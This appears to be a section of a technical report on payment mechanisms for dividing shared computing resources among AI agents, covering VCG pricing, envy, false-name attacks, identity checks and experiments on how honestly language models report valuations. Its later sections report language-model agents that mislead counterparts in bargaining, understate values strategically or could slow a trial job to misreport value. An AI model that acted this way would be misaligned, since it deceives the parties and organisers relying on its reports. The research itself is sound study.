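The VCG mechanism is one of the Groves mechanisms, which can raise or lower an agent's price by any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. According to Feldman and Lai, results by Green and Laffont and by Holmström show that for sufficiently rich classes of valuations, no other truthful mechanism always maximizes welfare. Impossibility results are therefore easier to prove, since one only has to rule out the Groves mechanisms.

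### Why nobody is envious when valuations are superadditive

Pápai (2003), in *Groves sealed bid auctions of heterogeneous objects with fair prices*, identified all the Groves prices that guarantee envy-freeness for superadditive valuations. The VCG prices are among them. Klein Elmalem and colleagues give a short proof, which shows that each agent pays at least as much as any other agent would give for its bundle:

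*q<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *v<sub>j</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) for every pair *i* and *j*.

The argument is much like the one for core outcomes. If agent *i* left, the others could keep their bundles and give *A<sub>i</sub>* to agent *j*. By superadditivity, this would add at least *v<sub>j</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) to their welfare. Agent *i*'s price is the difference between *W*<sub>−*i*</sub>, the highest welfare the others could reach without *i*, and their current welfare, so it is at least *v<sub>j</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*).

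Agent *j* would therefore gain nothing by getting *i*'s bundle at *i*'s price. Agent *j*'s utility is never negative, because it equals total welfare minus *W*<sub>−*j*</sub>, and adding an agent can't lower the highest possible welfare. So *j* doesn't envy *i*. In the example, agent 1 pays 9 for machines that the others value at 7 and 6.

With unwanted tasks, the corresponding condition is that doing two tasks together costs no more than doing them separately, for instance because they share a setup step. Yengin (2017) studies mechanisms that also make every agent indifferent between its own package and one common reference package. When the cost condition holds, some Groves mechanisms have this property and are also envy-free. If tasks cost more together than apart, no mechanism that assigns them efficiently can have both properties.

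### Paying everyone in advance

When the agents own the machines jointly, agents 2 and 3 could fairly object to receiving nothing. A sponsor can address this by paying every agent the same sum *C*, minus that agent's VCG price. The outcome is still envy-free because equal payments don't affect comparisons between agents, and agents still have no reason to lie because they can't influence a sum the sponsor has already fixed.

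*Fair and Truthful Mechanism with Limited Subsidy* sets *C* to an upper limit on any agent's value for the complete set. No price can exceed this limit, so no agent makes a net payment, and even agents without money can take part. If the limit is 12 in the running example, agent 1 receives 12 − 9 = 3 and the others receive 12 each. The total is 27, whereas 14 would be enough if the sponsor already knew the valuations.

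The sponsor has to fix *C* before seeing the reports. If it instead promised everyone the highest price charged, which is 9 here, agent 2 could report that machine *a* is worth 7.9 to it rather than 5. This would raise agent 1's price, and therefore everyone's payment, to 11.9.

Klein Elmalem and colleagues extend the method to unequal entitlements by paying each agent *C* times its entitlement. If agent 3's principal owned half of the cluster and the other two owned a quarter each, the advance payments could be 24, 12 and 12. The proof is almost the same. Per unit of entitlement, each agent values its own package at *C* or more and any other agent's package at *C* or less.

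Part of the extra cost is unavoidable, because a truthful mechanism sometimes has to pay agents who would not have been envious. *Fair and Truthful Mechanism with Limited Subsidy* illustrates this with two agents and one item that is worth either 0 or 1 to each. If both want the item, one gets it and the other needs a payment of at least 1 to avoid envy. If the agent who misses out doesn't want the item, it has no envy, but the sponsor must still pay it 1, or it would pretend to want the item.

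### What goes wrong with substitutes

Suppose there are two identical machines. Agent 1 values one at 10 and two at 16, and agent 2 values either one or two at 10. Welfare is highest, at 20, when each agent gets one. Agent 1 pays nothing, because agent 2 has no use for a second machine and would be no better off if agent 1 were absent. Agent 2 pays 6, because agent 1 would get the second machine if agent 2 were absent, and values it at 6. Agent 2 therefore envies agent 1, which got an identical machine for free.

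A different Groves mechanism solves the problem here. In *Truth and Envy with Capacitated Valuations*, Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2010) consider two agents and two items whose combined value to each agent is at most the sum of their separate values. They charge each agent the other agent's highest value for a single item, minus the other agent's value for its own bundle. In the example, both agents pay 10 − 10 = 0. But this method can require outside money. If agent 2 valued a machine at only 1, agent 1 would get both machines and pay 1, while agent 2 would receive 16 − 10 = 6, so a sponsor would have to provide the other 5.

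With three agents, there may be no solution. Cohen and colleagues credit Noam Nisan with an example in which agents 1 and 2 each need one of two identical machines and agent 3 needs both. Agent 1 values one machine at *x*, agent 2 values one at *y*, and agent 3 values the pair at *z*. To maximize welfare, the machines must go to agents 1 and 2 when *x* + *y* > *z* and to agent 3 when *x* + *y* < *z*.

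When agents 1 and 2 win, they hold identical machines, so they must pay the same price to avoid envy. Under a truthful mechanism, an agent's own report can affect its payment only by changing what it receives. So agent 1's price can't depend on *x*, and agent 2's can't depend on *y*. Since the prices are equal, they can depend only on *z*. When agent 3 wins, agents 1 and 2 both hold nothing and must receive equal payments, which can depend only on *z* for the same reason.

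Agent 1 starts winning when *x* rises above *z* − *y*. At that point it must be indifferent between winning and losing, or it would sometimes gain by lying. The price it pays when it wins plus the payment it receives when it loses must therefore equal *z* − *y*. If *z* is 10, the sum must be 8 when *y* is 2, and 4 when *y* is 6. But neither the price nor the payment can depend on *y*, so no mechanism works. The example needs only some jobs that use one machine and one that uses two, a mix that is surely common on a shared cluster.

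Pápai proved more generally that when valuations are unrestricted, no Groves mechanism is always envy-free. Feldman and Lai showed that a similar impossibility holds even without complements. In their setting, each agent has a publicly known limit on how many items it can use, and it values a bundle at the sum of its values for the best items within that limit. These valuations are submodular, which rules out complements, but with at least three agents and three items, no mechanism is always truthful, envy-free and welfare-maximizing. They proved this by writing the conditions on the payments as a linear program.

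In some special cases, payments can both prevent envy and make agents report truthfully. Cohen and colleagues proved that the VCG mechanism is envy-free if all agents have the same capacity. Feldman and Lai found mechanisms with both properties for two items, and for items that are each worth either 0 or 1 to an agent. The mechanism for 0-or-1 items must break ties between allocations in favor of agents with higher capacities.

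*Fair and Truthful Mechanism with Limited Subsidy* covers all submodular valuations in which an extra item always adds either 0 or 1. Its mechanism picks any allocation in which nobody holds a useless item and the smallest bundle is as large as possible, then the next smallest is as large as possible, and so on. It then pays a dollar to each agent that received the smallest bundle it could have received under any such allocation, unless that bundle is already among the largest. An agent that received a larger bundle than it would have under another of these allocations doesn't get the dollar, so every agent has the same utility whichever allocation the mechanism picks. The total subsidy is at most *n* − 1 dollars, the bound given earlier.

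This mechanism may leave some items unused. If it had to hand out every item while keeping the useful bundles as equal as possible, an agent could deny wanting items it expected to receive anyway, and so claim a larger share of the others. The subsidy could then grow in proportion to the number of items, even with only two agents.

For general monotone valuations, selling the complete set as a single item is truthful and envy-free, but it may not maximize welfare. The agent who values the set most buys it at a price equal to the second-highest value. In the example with substitutes, agent 1 gets both machines for 10, and welfare falls from 20 to 16.

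### Where the money goes

The VCG mechanism collects 9 in the running example. This is fine if an outside owner is selling the machines. But if the three agents own them jointly, 9 of the 12 units of welfare leave the group. Returning the revenue in equal shares would restore the incentive to lie. By reporting 7.9 for machine *a*, agent 2 could raise agent 1's price to 11.9 and its own share from 3 to almost 4.

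No scheme of refunds fully solves this. Suppose two agents with values *x* and *y* want one machine, and each value can be anything from 0 to 10. Under a Groves mechanism, each agent's utility is total welfare *W* minus an amount that depends only on the other's report, so the utilities are *W* − *h*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) and *W* − *h*<sub>2</sub>(*x*). If transfers are balanced, these add up to *W*, which gives

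*W* = *h*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) + *h*<sub>2</sub>(*x*).

If each value is either 0 or 10, the formula implies that the welfare when both are 0 plus the welfare when both are 10 equals the sum of the welfares in the two mixed cases, because both totals contain the same four terms. But the first total is 0 + 10 = 10 and the second is 10 + 10 = 20.

In *Fairness and Welfare in Division of Goods When Utility is Transferable*, Cavallo credits Green and Laffont with the general result for unrestricted valuations and shows that a similar conflict arises when each agent can receive only one item. Payments can remove envy over a single machine only if it goes to the agent who values it most, which maximizes welfare. A truthful rule with balanced transfers cannot always do this, so it must sometimes cause envy or leave the machine unused.

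Cavallo's redistribution mechanism, which generalizes an earlier one by Martin Bailey, starts with the VCG outcome and returns part of the revenue to the agents. For each agent, it finds the lowest revenue that VCG could have collected across all of that agent's possible reports, holding the other reports fixed, and pays the agent 1/*n* of this amount. The agent's own report doesn't affect this payment, so the mechanism remains truthful. The total paid never exceeds the revenue, because each of the *n* payments is at most 1/*n* of it.

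In the running example, revenue is lowest for each agent's possible reports when that agent reports no interest in the machines. Without agent 1, agents 2 and 3 would pay 2 each, for a total of 4. Agent 1 would pay 6 without agent 2 and 7 without agent 3. The refunds are therefore 4/3, 2 and 7/3, and the agents end up with utilities of 13/3, 2 and 7/3. The group keeps about 8.7 of the 12 units of welfare, up from 3. But agent 2 now envies agent 3, which also holds no machine but received 1/3 more.

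Cavallo simulated groups of agents who could each receive at most one item, with values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent's envy is the gap between its utility and the utility it would get from its favourite package, as a share of the utility from that favourite package. The envy column averages this over all agents. The figures are for groups of ten.

| Items | Welfare kept under VCG | Welfare kept with redistribution | Envy with redistribution |
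|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 94% | 1.3% |
| 9 | 27% | 39% | 10.9% |
| 8 | 20% | 90% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 98% | 1.2% |

VCG produced no envy in any of these cases. Redistribution does poorly with nine items, probably because if any agent dropped out, the other nine could have one item each. They would then hardly compete, so there would be little revenue to base a refund on.

Small groups also recover less. With three agents and one item, the group keeps 77% of the welfare, and with two agents it gets no refund. In the earlier example of two agents with values from 0 to 10, VCG sends half of the expected welfare out of the group. Knaster payments keep all of it in the group, even though both agents lie. Two agents who jointly own a machine may therefore do better to accept some lying and envy than to lose welfare to ensure truthful reports. When ten agents compete for one machine, ensuring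 truthful reports loses only about 2% of the welfare.

### What truthfulness assumes

The proof that VCG is truthful assumes that the mechanism finds the best allocation, which can be hard when items are complements. Suppose the mechanism instead uses Aziz's merging algorithm, and agent 2 starts with machine *a* and agent 3 with *b*. With truthful reports, the algorithm stops immediately and agent 1 gets nothing. If agent 1 falsely reports that *a* alone is worth 6 to it instead of 2, the algorithm gives it *a* and then *b*. Agent 1 pays 9 for a pair worth 12 to it, so it gains 3 by lying.

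A truthful mechanism also protects only against agents who lie independently. If agents 2 and 3 each report a value of 12 for the machine that suits them, they win both machines and pay only 2 each. Agent 2's utility rises from 0 to 3 and agent 3's from 0 to 2, while agent 1's falls from 3 to 0. A single agent that could take part under two names might do the same.

An agent must also know its own valuation, and VCG may need a value for every possible bundle. If agent 1 mistakenly believed that the pair was worth 8 and reported that value, the machines would go to the other agents, and its principal would miss a gain of 3, just as if agent 1 had lied.

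Finally, the agent must act to maximize its utility, including the money. An agent told only to get both machines might report a value of 1,000. If the others' reports pushed the price to 15, it would still buy the machines, which are worth only 12 to its principal. An agent that cares about money may still have no reason to report accurately. Agent 2 ends up with nothing whether it reports 5 or 7.9 for machine *a*, but the higher report makes agent 1 pay 2.9 more. Carelessness, or a slight preference for seeing a rival pay more, would be enough to change the result.

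## What happens when one agent can appear under several names?

When a rule pays every participant, an agent can collect several payments by appearing under several names. This always works under Knaster payments, even if the agent knows nothing about the others' reports. Under the VCG mechanism, an agent can sometimes use false names to win complementary items without paying. The outcome may be envy-free among the names even though a principal behind one of them envies another principal. No rule that makes false names useless can always maximize welfare, so it matters whether the organiser can tell which agents belong to the same principal.

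### One share per name

In the running example, agent 1 gets both machines and Knaster payments split the welfare of 12 equally. Agent 3 gets no machine and receives a payment of 4. If agent 3 registers a second name that reports no interest in the machines, the welfare is split among four names, each with a utility of 3, and agent 3 collects 6. With *k* names it collects 12*k*/(*k* + 2). With ten names it collects 10, and agents 1 and 2 each have a utility of 1.

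Other payment rules have the same weakness:

| Rule | Agent 3 under one name | Agent 3 under two names | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knaster payments | 4 | 6 | Agents 1 and 2 lose 1 each |
| Smallest subsidies | 7 | 14 | The sponsor pays 7 more |
| VCG with an advance payment of 12 | 12 | 24 | The sponsor pays 12 more |

Under Knaster payments, an agent that adds a name and reports no interest under it avoids the risk of a false valuation, because the extra name leaves the allocation unchanged and always brings the agent another share.

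*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) studies the same problem for a fixed reward that players share in proportion to the number of names each uses. In computer security, using false names this way is called a Sybil attack. If names are free, adding another always increases a player's share, so players never have a reason to stop. A small cost per name may not stop them either. In the paper's example, the reward is 10, each name costs 0.1, and the other players have three names between them. A player then nets 2.4 with one name and 3.8 with two.

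Such a race can waste most of the welfare. If names cost 0.1 each in the running example, it is an equilibrium for each of the three agents to register 27 names. Each agent still receives a third of the 12, but it spends 2.7 on names and keeps 1.3 instead of 4.

Software can appear under several names more easily than a human heir can. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that only a link to particular hardware could enforce uniqueness. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one for every 88. Running many agents need not involve deception. A principal with forty independent jobs might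 sensibly run forty agents, but a rule that pays per agent would reward it for doing so.

Whether two agents should count as one depends on whose valuation matters. If the principal's valuation matters, two different models that both work for Nadia are one participant. If the models' own preferences counted, each copy of a model might have its own claim, and whoever could run the most copies would control the division.

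### Splitting a bid under VCG

Now suppose there are only two agents. Both value only the pair {*a*, *b*}, agent 1 at 12 and agent 2 at 8. If each reports truthfully under a single name, agent 1 wins the pair and pays 8.

Agent 2 could instead enter under two names, one bidding 12 for *a* and the other 12 for *b*. Together they outbid agent 1 by 24 to 12. Each name pays nothing, because the total reported welfare of the other bidders is 12 with or without it. Agent 2 gets the pair for free, and true welfare falls from 12 to 8.

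Agent 1 envies neither name, because a single machine is worth nothing to it. VCG's guarantee of envy-freeness for superadditive valuations therefore holds, but only among the names. Agent 1 envies the two names together, because they hold a pair worth 12 to it and paid nothing. If the organiser had treated the two bids as one, agent 2 would have paid 12 for a pair worth 8 to it.

The attack relies on exaggerated bids and can backfire. If agent 1 valued the pair at 20, each name would pay 20 − 12 = 8, and agent 2 would lose 8 overall. But *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example without exaggeration. A bidder values each of two goods at 7 and both at 14, while its rival wants only the pair, at 12. Under one name, the bidder pays 12. Under two names that each bid 7 for one good, each bid lowers the other name's price to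 12 − 7 = 5, so the bidder pays 10 in total.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that bidders can't gain from using false names under VCG if a newcomer never adds more welfare to a larger group of bidders than to a smaller group within it. This condition holds for identical items when each extra item adds no more to a bidder's value than the one before. It can fail when goods are complements. In the example, a bidder who values one good at 7 adds nothing if the only other bidder values the pair at 12. If a third bidder values the second good at 7, the first bidder adds 2, because welfare rises from 12 to 14.

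The valuations that make VCG envy-free can also let an agent gain by using false names. When the machines are identical and each extra one is worth less to an agent, agents can't gain from false names under VCG, but they may envy each other. With additive valuations, VCG has neither problem.

### Envy toward groups

Agent 1's complaint about the pair of names is an instance of what Todo and colleagues call envy of an individual toward a group. If *q<sub>j</sub>* is the price agent *j* pays, there is no such envy when

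*v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) − *q<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *v<sub>i</sub>*(∪ *A<sub>j</sub>*) − Σ *q<sub>j</sub>*

for every agent *i* and every group *S*, where the union and the sum cover the members of *S*. The group may include *i* itself.

This kind of envy can arise even when every agent is honest. Suppose one agent values two items at 10, but only as a pair, and two other agents want one item each, at values of 6 and 7. VCG gives the items to the other two, who pay 3 and 4. The first agent envies neither of them individually, but it would rather have both items for their combined payment of 7 than get nothing.

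Todo and colleagues connect this envy to false-name-proofness, which means that no agent can do better than report its true valuation under a single name. They proved that if every agent wants just one specific bundle, a false-name-proof rule never leaves an agent envious of a group. If some agent did envy a group, we could replace the group with a newcomer that has the same valuation as the envious agent. The two want the same bundle, so at most one can win it, and a rule that treats identical bidders alike must leave both with a utility of zero. But the newcomer could do better by entering under the group's names, repeating its members' reports, and getting the group's items for less than the newcomer values them, so the rule would not be false-name-proof.

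A rule can prevent envy even between groups and still let agents gain from using false names. Todo and colleagues describe a truthful rule like this, which bases an agent's price for a bundle on the highest value per item that any rival reports for an overlapping bundle. Checking for envy toward groups can therefore expose a weakness in a rule, but it can't show that the rule is safe from false names.

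Their results concern sales, where buyers pay and never receive money. Compensation makes the standard impossible to meet. If agent *j* receives a positive transfer, and extra items never lower an agent's value, any other agent *i* would prefer its own package plus *j*'s to its own alone, so it envies the group consisting of *i* and *j*. Under Knaster payments in the running example, agent 2 has 4 and would rather have the 8 that agents 2 and 3 receive together. Payments that remove envy between individuals thus give an agent a reason to collect them under two names.

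### What false-name-proofness costs

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof rule always maximizes welfare. Suppose a rule did both. One agent values item *a* at 10, another values item *b* at 10, and a third wants only the pair, which it values at 12, so the first two win. Each of them would still win by reporting any value above 2, so neither can be charged more than 2. Otherwise, it could report a lower value and pay less.

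If a single agent that values each machine at 10 and the pair at 20 replaces the first two, it could imitate them by using two names, so under one name it must pay at most 4. But then an agent that values each machine at 5 and the pair at 10 could claim those higher values and also win for at most 4. This agent should have lost to the one with a value of 12, so it gains at least 6 by lying, and the rule is not truthful.

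Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* that a false-name-proof rule for *m* items can guarantee at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the maximum welfare. That is two thirds for two items and less than 10% for twenty. The proof covers rules that use no randomness and treat all items alike. It also assumes that an agent who is winning every item still wins when the seller adds an item that only this agent wants.

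Suppose there are two machines, and one agent wants the pair at 12, a second wants *a* at just under 12, and a third wants *b* at just under 6. Serving the last two would produce welfare of almost 18, but the rule must give the pair to the first agent, which produces only 12. If the third agent could win, two agents bidding just under 12 for different machines would also win, and each would pay less than 6. An agent that wanted only *a*, and would lose to the first agent under one name, could then place both bids under two names and pay slightly less in total than *a* is worth to it.

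Selling all *m* items as one bundle is truthful and false-name-proof, but it guarantees only 1/*m* of the maximum welfare. Iwasaki and colleagues designed a rule that guarantees 2/(*m* + 1) when each agent wants one specific bundle. Neither rule includes a way to return the revenue to the agents, and paying an equal share to each name would again reward agents for using several names.

### When agents don't know the other bids

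These limits concern the worst case, and an attacker may not know enough to profit. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2019), in *VCG Under False-name Attacks*, assume that agents know only how likely different bids are. Two identical items are for sale, and each agent wants either one or both. In one example, an agent values the pair at 1. If its rival bids 0.8 for the pair, splitting the agent's bid between two names lowers the total it pays from 0.8 to 0.6. If the rival bids 0.4 for just one item, splitting raises the total from 0.4 to 0.8, because both names pay for displacing the same rival.

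With two agents, honest bidding under one name is an equilibrium for any distribution of values if each agent has at least a two-thirds probability of wanting only one item. With three or more agents, no probability below 1 is enough for every distribution, but one half was enough for the uniform distribution and several related ones that Gafni and colleagues checked. These results are encouraging for clusters that run many small jobs, but less so when most jobs need several machines or when the same agents meet every night.

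*Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (Gafni and Tennenholtz, 2022) obtains a stronger result by assuming that agents are cautious. A cautious agent compares two strategies only in situations where their results differ, and prefers the one with the better worst case. If every agent behaves this way and bids come in small fixed steps, VCG maximizes welfare despite false names. Cautious agents avoid bids that add up to more than an item or bundle is worth to them, which rules out the attack with two bids of 12. Caution does not protect Knaster payments, because extra names that report no interest can never lose money.

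### Fees, identity checks and payments per principal

An organiser can charge for each name. Under Knaster payments with *n* agents, a second name raises an agent's share from *W*/*n* to 2*W*/(*n* + 1), so the fee must be at least

*W*(*n* − 1) / (*n*(*n* + 1)).

In the running example the fee is 2, half of what each agent receives. With ten agents, the fee is about 82% of what each receives. Honest agents pay it too, unless the organiser can tell which names are extra. Returning the fees equally among the names would cancel them, so the money has to go elsewhere.

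Mazorra Roig and Della Penna propose shrinking the total reward as more names appear. If names are free and every name gets the same amount, that amount must fall by at least half with each added name, or an agent could gain by adding one. With 12 available to share, three agents could then receive at most 3 each, and ten agents would receive less than 2% of the 12 in total.

Fees can work better in large markets. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) studies an exchange without transferable money and finds that the cost per name needed to deter false names falls as the market grows, because each name has less influence on prices. A Knaster share does not shrink this way if total welfare grows with the number of agents.

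Identity checks would be cheaper for honest agents, but checking that each name is genuine is not enough. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists a swarm of individually valid identities as one of its threats. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each human principal at most one root credential and binding every agent to its principal, so that others can see which agents belong together. The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues such credentials, and nobody can compel people who host their own agents to adopt them.

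*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a system that ties each agent to a verified legal entity. This makes new names harder to get, though a principal that controls several companies would still have several names. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests that uniqueness could instead be established by model fingerprints, statements from operators, or collateral that an agent could lose. Fingerprints seem the least suitable for dividing resources, since many principals use the same model and one principal can use several models.

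Once the organiser knows which identities each principal controls, it can pay each principal once. Nag proves that an allocation can be fair among identities but unfair among the principals who control them, and recommends adding up everything a principal's identities receive. The organiser then needs the principal's value for the combined bundle, which may differ from the sum of its agents' values. For example, two agents might each report a value of 10 for a machine, although their principal needs only one of the two jobs done.

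An agent can still get around identity checks by recruiting an outsider, because both are genuine, separate principals. In the running example, agent 3 could persuade an outsider to register and hand over 2 of the 3 the outsider receives. Agent 3 would then have 5 instead of 4, and the outsider would keep 1.

Fixed entitlements close this loophole. If each principal's share of *W* depends on how much of the cluster it owns, an outsider who owns none of it gets no share, and extra names only divide an owner's share. Splitting bids doesn't help either, because a principal could get the same bundle and total payment under one name by reporting, for each bundle, the highest total value its several names would have reported for it. It can still misreport its values, but false names give it no new way to gain. The organiser has to settle who owns what before the agents report anything, which is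 easy when departments have paid for a shared cluster and much harder on an open network where the resource has no agreed owners.

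## How reliably can the valuations of AI systems be elicited?

Elicitation means finding out an agent's valuation by asking it or observing its choices. Experiments suggest that AI systems can usually convey which of two options is better, and that strong models rarely make mistakes in simple choices. AI systems are much less reliable at conveying how much better one option is, and side payments depend on that difference. The experiments with complementary items used models that represent people, and those on models' own preferences involved only single choices.

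### Four ways a reported value can be wrong

Suppose an organiser asks agent 1 what both machines are worth to it, and the true answer is 12. Four different problems could spoil the reply:

| Problem | What the replies might look like | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 11, 13, 12 and 12 on four tries | Averaging repeated replies |
| Dependence on wording | 12 if the question mentions "servers", 9 if it mentions "nodes" | Varying the wording and the order of options |
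| Strategic misreporting | 12 if nothing is at stake, 9.1 if the reply sets a payment | A truthful mechanism |
| No settled preference | Various numbers, with no true value behind them | Letting the agent decline to answer |

A single reply can't show whether a stated valuation is noisy, skewed by the wording of the question, or not based on any preference. Asking the same question many times and averaging the replies reduces noise but doesn't correct an error caused by the wording. A missing preference is the easiest problem to overlook, because the replies can be averaged even if there is no preference to measure.

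### Learning a principal's valuation

A language model can learn roughly what a principal wants from far fewer questions than older methods need. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested this in combinatorial auctions, where people bid on bundles of items. Each bidder has a proxy, a program that questions the bidder and gives the auctioneer a list of bundles with values. The auctioneer values any unlisted bundle at the same amount as the most valuable listed bundle it contains, then computes an allocation and prices from the lists. If a bidder would prefer a different bundle at those prices, its proxy updates the list, and the process repeats until every bidder is satisfied.

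The classical proxy learns one bundle at a time. If agent 1 were the bidder, it would eventually reply that it would rather have both machines. The proxy would ask how much the pair is worth, then how much value remains without *a* and without *b*. Since removing either machine lowers the value, the proxy would list the pair at 12. A language-model proxy can instead estimate the values of all bundles from what the bidder has already told it, for instance that the job barely runs on one machine. The best version also begins by choosing and asking an open question.

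Each auction offered six items to three simulated bidders. In one, the items were Apple headphones, tablets and pencils, so some were substitutes and others complements. The classical proxy needed ten interactions with each bidder to reach 75% of the highest possible welfare. A language-model proxy that guessed values needed four, and asking the open question reduced this to two. A hybrid that later switched to the classical method eventually learned the valuations exactly, but it took about ten more interactions than the classical proxy alone.

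The "true" valuations also came from a language model. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of 27 bidders, with dollar values for some bundles and rules for combining items, and then priced all 64 possible bundles for each bidder. The same model ran the proxies, which may have guessed well partly because one model both wrote and interpreted the descriptions. It is reassuring that Gemini 1.5 Flash assigned broadly similar values to the same descriptions. The researchers also added items one by one and then removed them, asking each question ten times, and the replies varied little and rose with the size of the bundle. Real people may be less consistent, and the experiment assumed that bidders are honest with their proxies.

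The proxies that estimate values also understate them by design, multiplying each estimate by 0.75 so that bidders don't overpay. In the running example, this would turn a correct estimate of 12 for agent 1 into 9, which is no more than agents 2 and 3 could produce with the machines.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to assign each student a bundle of five courses without using money. Some business schools already use a system in which students enter a value for each course and adjustments for pairs of courses that go well or badly together, but students often make mistakes. In the experiment, each student also supplies one paragraph of free text. A language model reads it and answers about 300 questions on which of two bundles the student would prefer. These answers help train a neural network that predicts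 the student's value for any bundle.

The true values came from a simulator built to reproduce the mistakes that students made in a laboratory. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, turned the values into paragraphs without exact numbers. The proxies then answered 72% to 75% of the comparisons correctly. On average, students received bundles worth 19% more than they would have with their original reports alone, although 26% of them did worse. Every course had unlimited places, so students did not compete for them.

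The remaining errors were large. Before the extra text, the network's predictions were worse than guessing an average value for every bundle. Afterwards, they explained 22% of the variation in value across bundles, and only 14% among the most valuable tenth. That was enough to choose better courses, but it would be a poor basis for payments. Comparing bundles only with each other also can't produce a dollar value, so at some point the proxy has to compare a bundle with a sum of money.

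Some of these errors were probably systematic. When the researchers simulated a proxy that made random mistakes and was right 70% of the time, the value of students' bundles rose by 26.5%. The real proxies were slightly more accurate but raised it by only 19% to 22%. Random mistakes tend to cancel over 300 comparisons, while errors from consistently misreading a student's paragraph add up. Accuracy fell to 60% when the model wasn't instructed to reason step by step.

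Both experiments relied mainly on small models from 2024. In a pilot, OpenAI's more capable o1 answered over 80% of the comparisons correctly, but the researchers stopped using it because of its price. Current models would probably do better still, but they can't recover details that a principal never mentioned.

### Do agents report the values they know?

An agent that knows a valuation may still misreport it. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models bidding in groups of three. Each model was told what the item was worth to it and instructed to maximise its expected profit. In a second-price auction, which is the VCG mechanism for a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so honest bidding is best. The table gives the average gap between bid and value, as a percentage of the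 average value. The figures for people are reconstructed from published laboratory results.

| Bidders | Average error | Most errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | Almost none |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | Too low |
| People | 5.6% | Too high |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | Too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | Too high |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | Too low |

GPT-5 mini, the only one of these models that reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly its value in auctions where honesty was the best strategy. But it was just as close to the best strategy in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids and three bidders do best by each bidding two thirds of their value. Its bids were within 0.1% of that on average. An organiser who uses Knaster payments, which also reward understatement, should expect capable agents to understate their values.

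The weaker models' errors look more like misunderstandings than strategy. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) found that four older models bid too low in second-price auctions, by between 0.5 and 5.3 on average when values ranged from 0 to 49. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o stated this kind of plan in 60% to 68% of cases, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

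Presentation made a large difference. When the price rose in small steps and models only had to decide whether to stay in, the average shortfall fell to between 0.1 and 1.2. In the original format, explaining what happens when a bid wins or loses cut the average absolute error from 3.20 to 1.29, while telling the models to be risk-averse raised it to 4.71. When models ranked schools under a rule that makes honest rankings best, a short explanation that a rejection doesn't hurt a student's chances elsewhere reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2% to 0.2%.

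An organiser can't judge honesty from an agent's explanation alone. When Zhu and colleagues prompted agents to consider the worst case, the share of plans that discussed it rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids did not clearly improve. They also tested more capable models, which already bid close to their values and so had little to gain from better instructions.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found a similar contrast between two models under one truthful mechanism. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its true value in all 30 runs, and the older Llama 3.1 8B did so only once. Scout had seemed less truthful in an earlier set of runs because the software took the first number in each reply as the bid instead of the last. Apparent noise in a model's reports can therefore come from the software that reads them.

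In ordinary bargaining, no rule rewards honesty, and models sometimes mislead each other. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller that would have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price" to a buyer that didn't know the seller's limit. But models don't exploit private information very well. Agents with such information made softer opening offers and conceded more, so they didn't get better prices.

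*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply deals in which a buyer that wants a large quantity can get better terms by pretending to want a small one. Buyers that wanted a large quantity did this at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation. They did it least in the condition where theory predicts it most, so they do not seem to have calculated when it would benefit them.

Newer models make mistakes in bargaining too. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, even though it knew its own value or cost. In another conversation, which included a false claim about cost, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling to GPT-5.1. It rejected a final price that would have given it 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, so both got nothing.

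All these experiments concern single items or simple deals, not bundles with complements. The researchers also assigned the values, so they could recognise a false report. An organiser who receives a report of 9.1 from agent 1 has no known value to check it against. The organiser can partly test for false reports by asking for values under a truthful mechanism and then under another rule. If an agent's reports fall only when understatement would benefit it, strategy is a more likely explanation than noise.

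### When performance can measure value

Reading a programmed objective doesn't always reveal what a bundle is worth, because the formula often scores the results of using the bundle, which aren't known until the job has run. The organiser can instead measure performance by running a short sample of agent 1's job on machine *a*, on machine *b* and on both, which might give scores of 2, 2 and 12.

Running trials works if they use few resources, can be repeated, and resemble the full job. Processing speed is a good candidate for this method, and averaging several trials removes most of the noise from other activity on the machines. There is then no need to ask the agent, although an agent that controls its own job could still misreport strategically by slowing the job down during the trial.

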